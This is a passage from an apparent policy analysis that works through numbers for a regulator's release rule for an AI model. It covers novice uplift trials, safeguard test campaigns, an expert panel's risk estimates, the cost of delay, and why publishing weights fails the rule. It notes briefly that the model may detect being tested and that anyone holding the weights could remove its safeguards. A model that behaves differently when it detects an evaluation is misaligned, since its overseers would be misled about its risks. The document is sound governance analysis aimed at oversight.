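| Novices in the trial, none successful | Upper bound on *u* | Largest acceptable *s* | Test campaigns needed, none successful |
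|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 50% (assumed) | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 60 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 20 | 60 |

The company has run no trial, so it would need 30,000 clean campaigns. That is impractical, so the rule blocks general release for now, whichever of the five experts is right. The company could still offer the model to organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked.

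Suppose it then runs a trial with 300 novices and 600 test campaigns, and no novice or campaign succeeds. The two bounds together hold with at least 90% confidence, and the company meets the target. If one novice had succeeded, the bound on *u* would have risen to about 1.6%, and the company would have needed about 950 campaigns without a success. Because the model may detect that it is being tested, the regulator should give most weight to safeguards that work separately from the model, such as a filter on its answers.

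The panel then looks at the results. Its original median was 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. If Expert C accepts the new evidence, C's estimate falls to at most 1 in 100,000. Experts A and B were already at or below the limit, so the median no longer exceeds it, whatever D and E estimate. The regulator can then approve general access through the company's own servers for a year.

Expert E might reply that there could be 20 dangerous groups a year instead of two. That increase alone would use up the safety margin, so the regulator should check the figure with intelligence agencies before approving the release and again at each review.

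The company can fairly complain about the cost. If the model would earn $1 billion a year, a three-month delay costs $250 million in revenue, while Expert C's original estimate implies an expected loss of $13.7 million a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would not justify the delay. The rule is stricter because the legislature chose to limit rare disasters more than their average cost would justify, and voters may disagree with that choice. The company could shorten the delay by recruiting novices and agreeing on the trial's design before training ends.

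The same evidence would not justify publishing the weights. Anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards, so *s* would be 1 and *u* would have to be 1 in 20,000 or lower. To show that, the company would need a trial in which 60,000 novices all failed.
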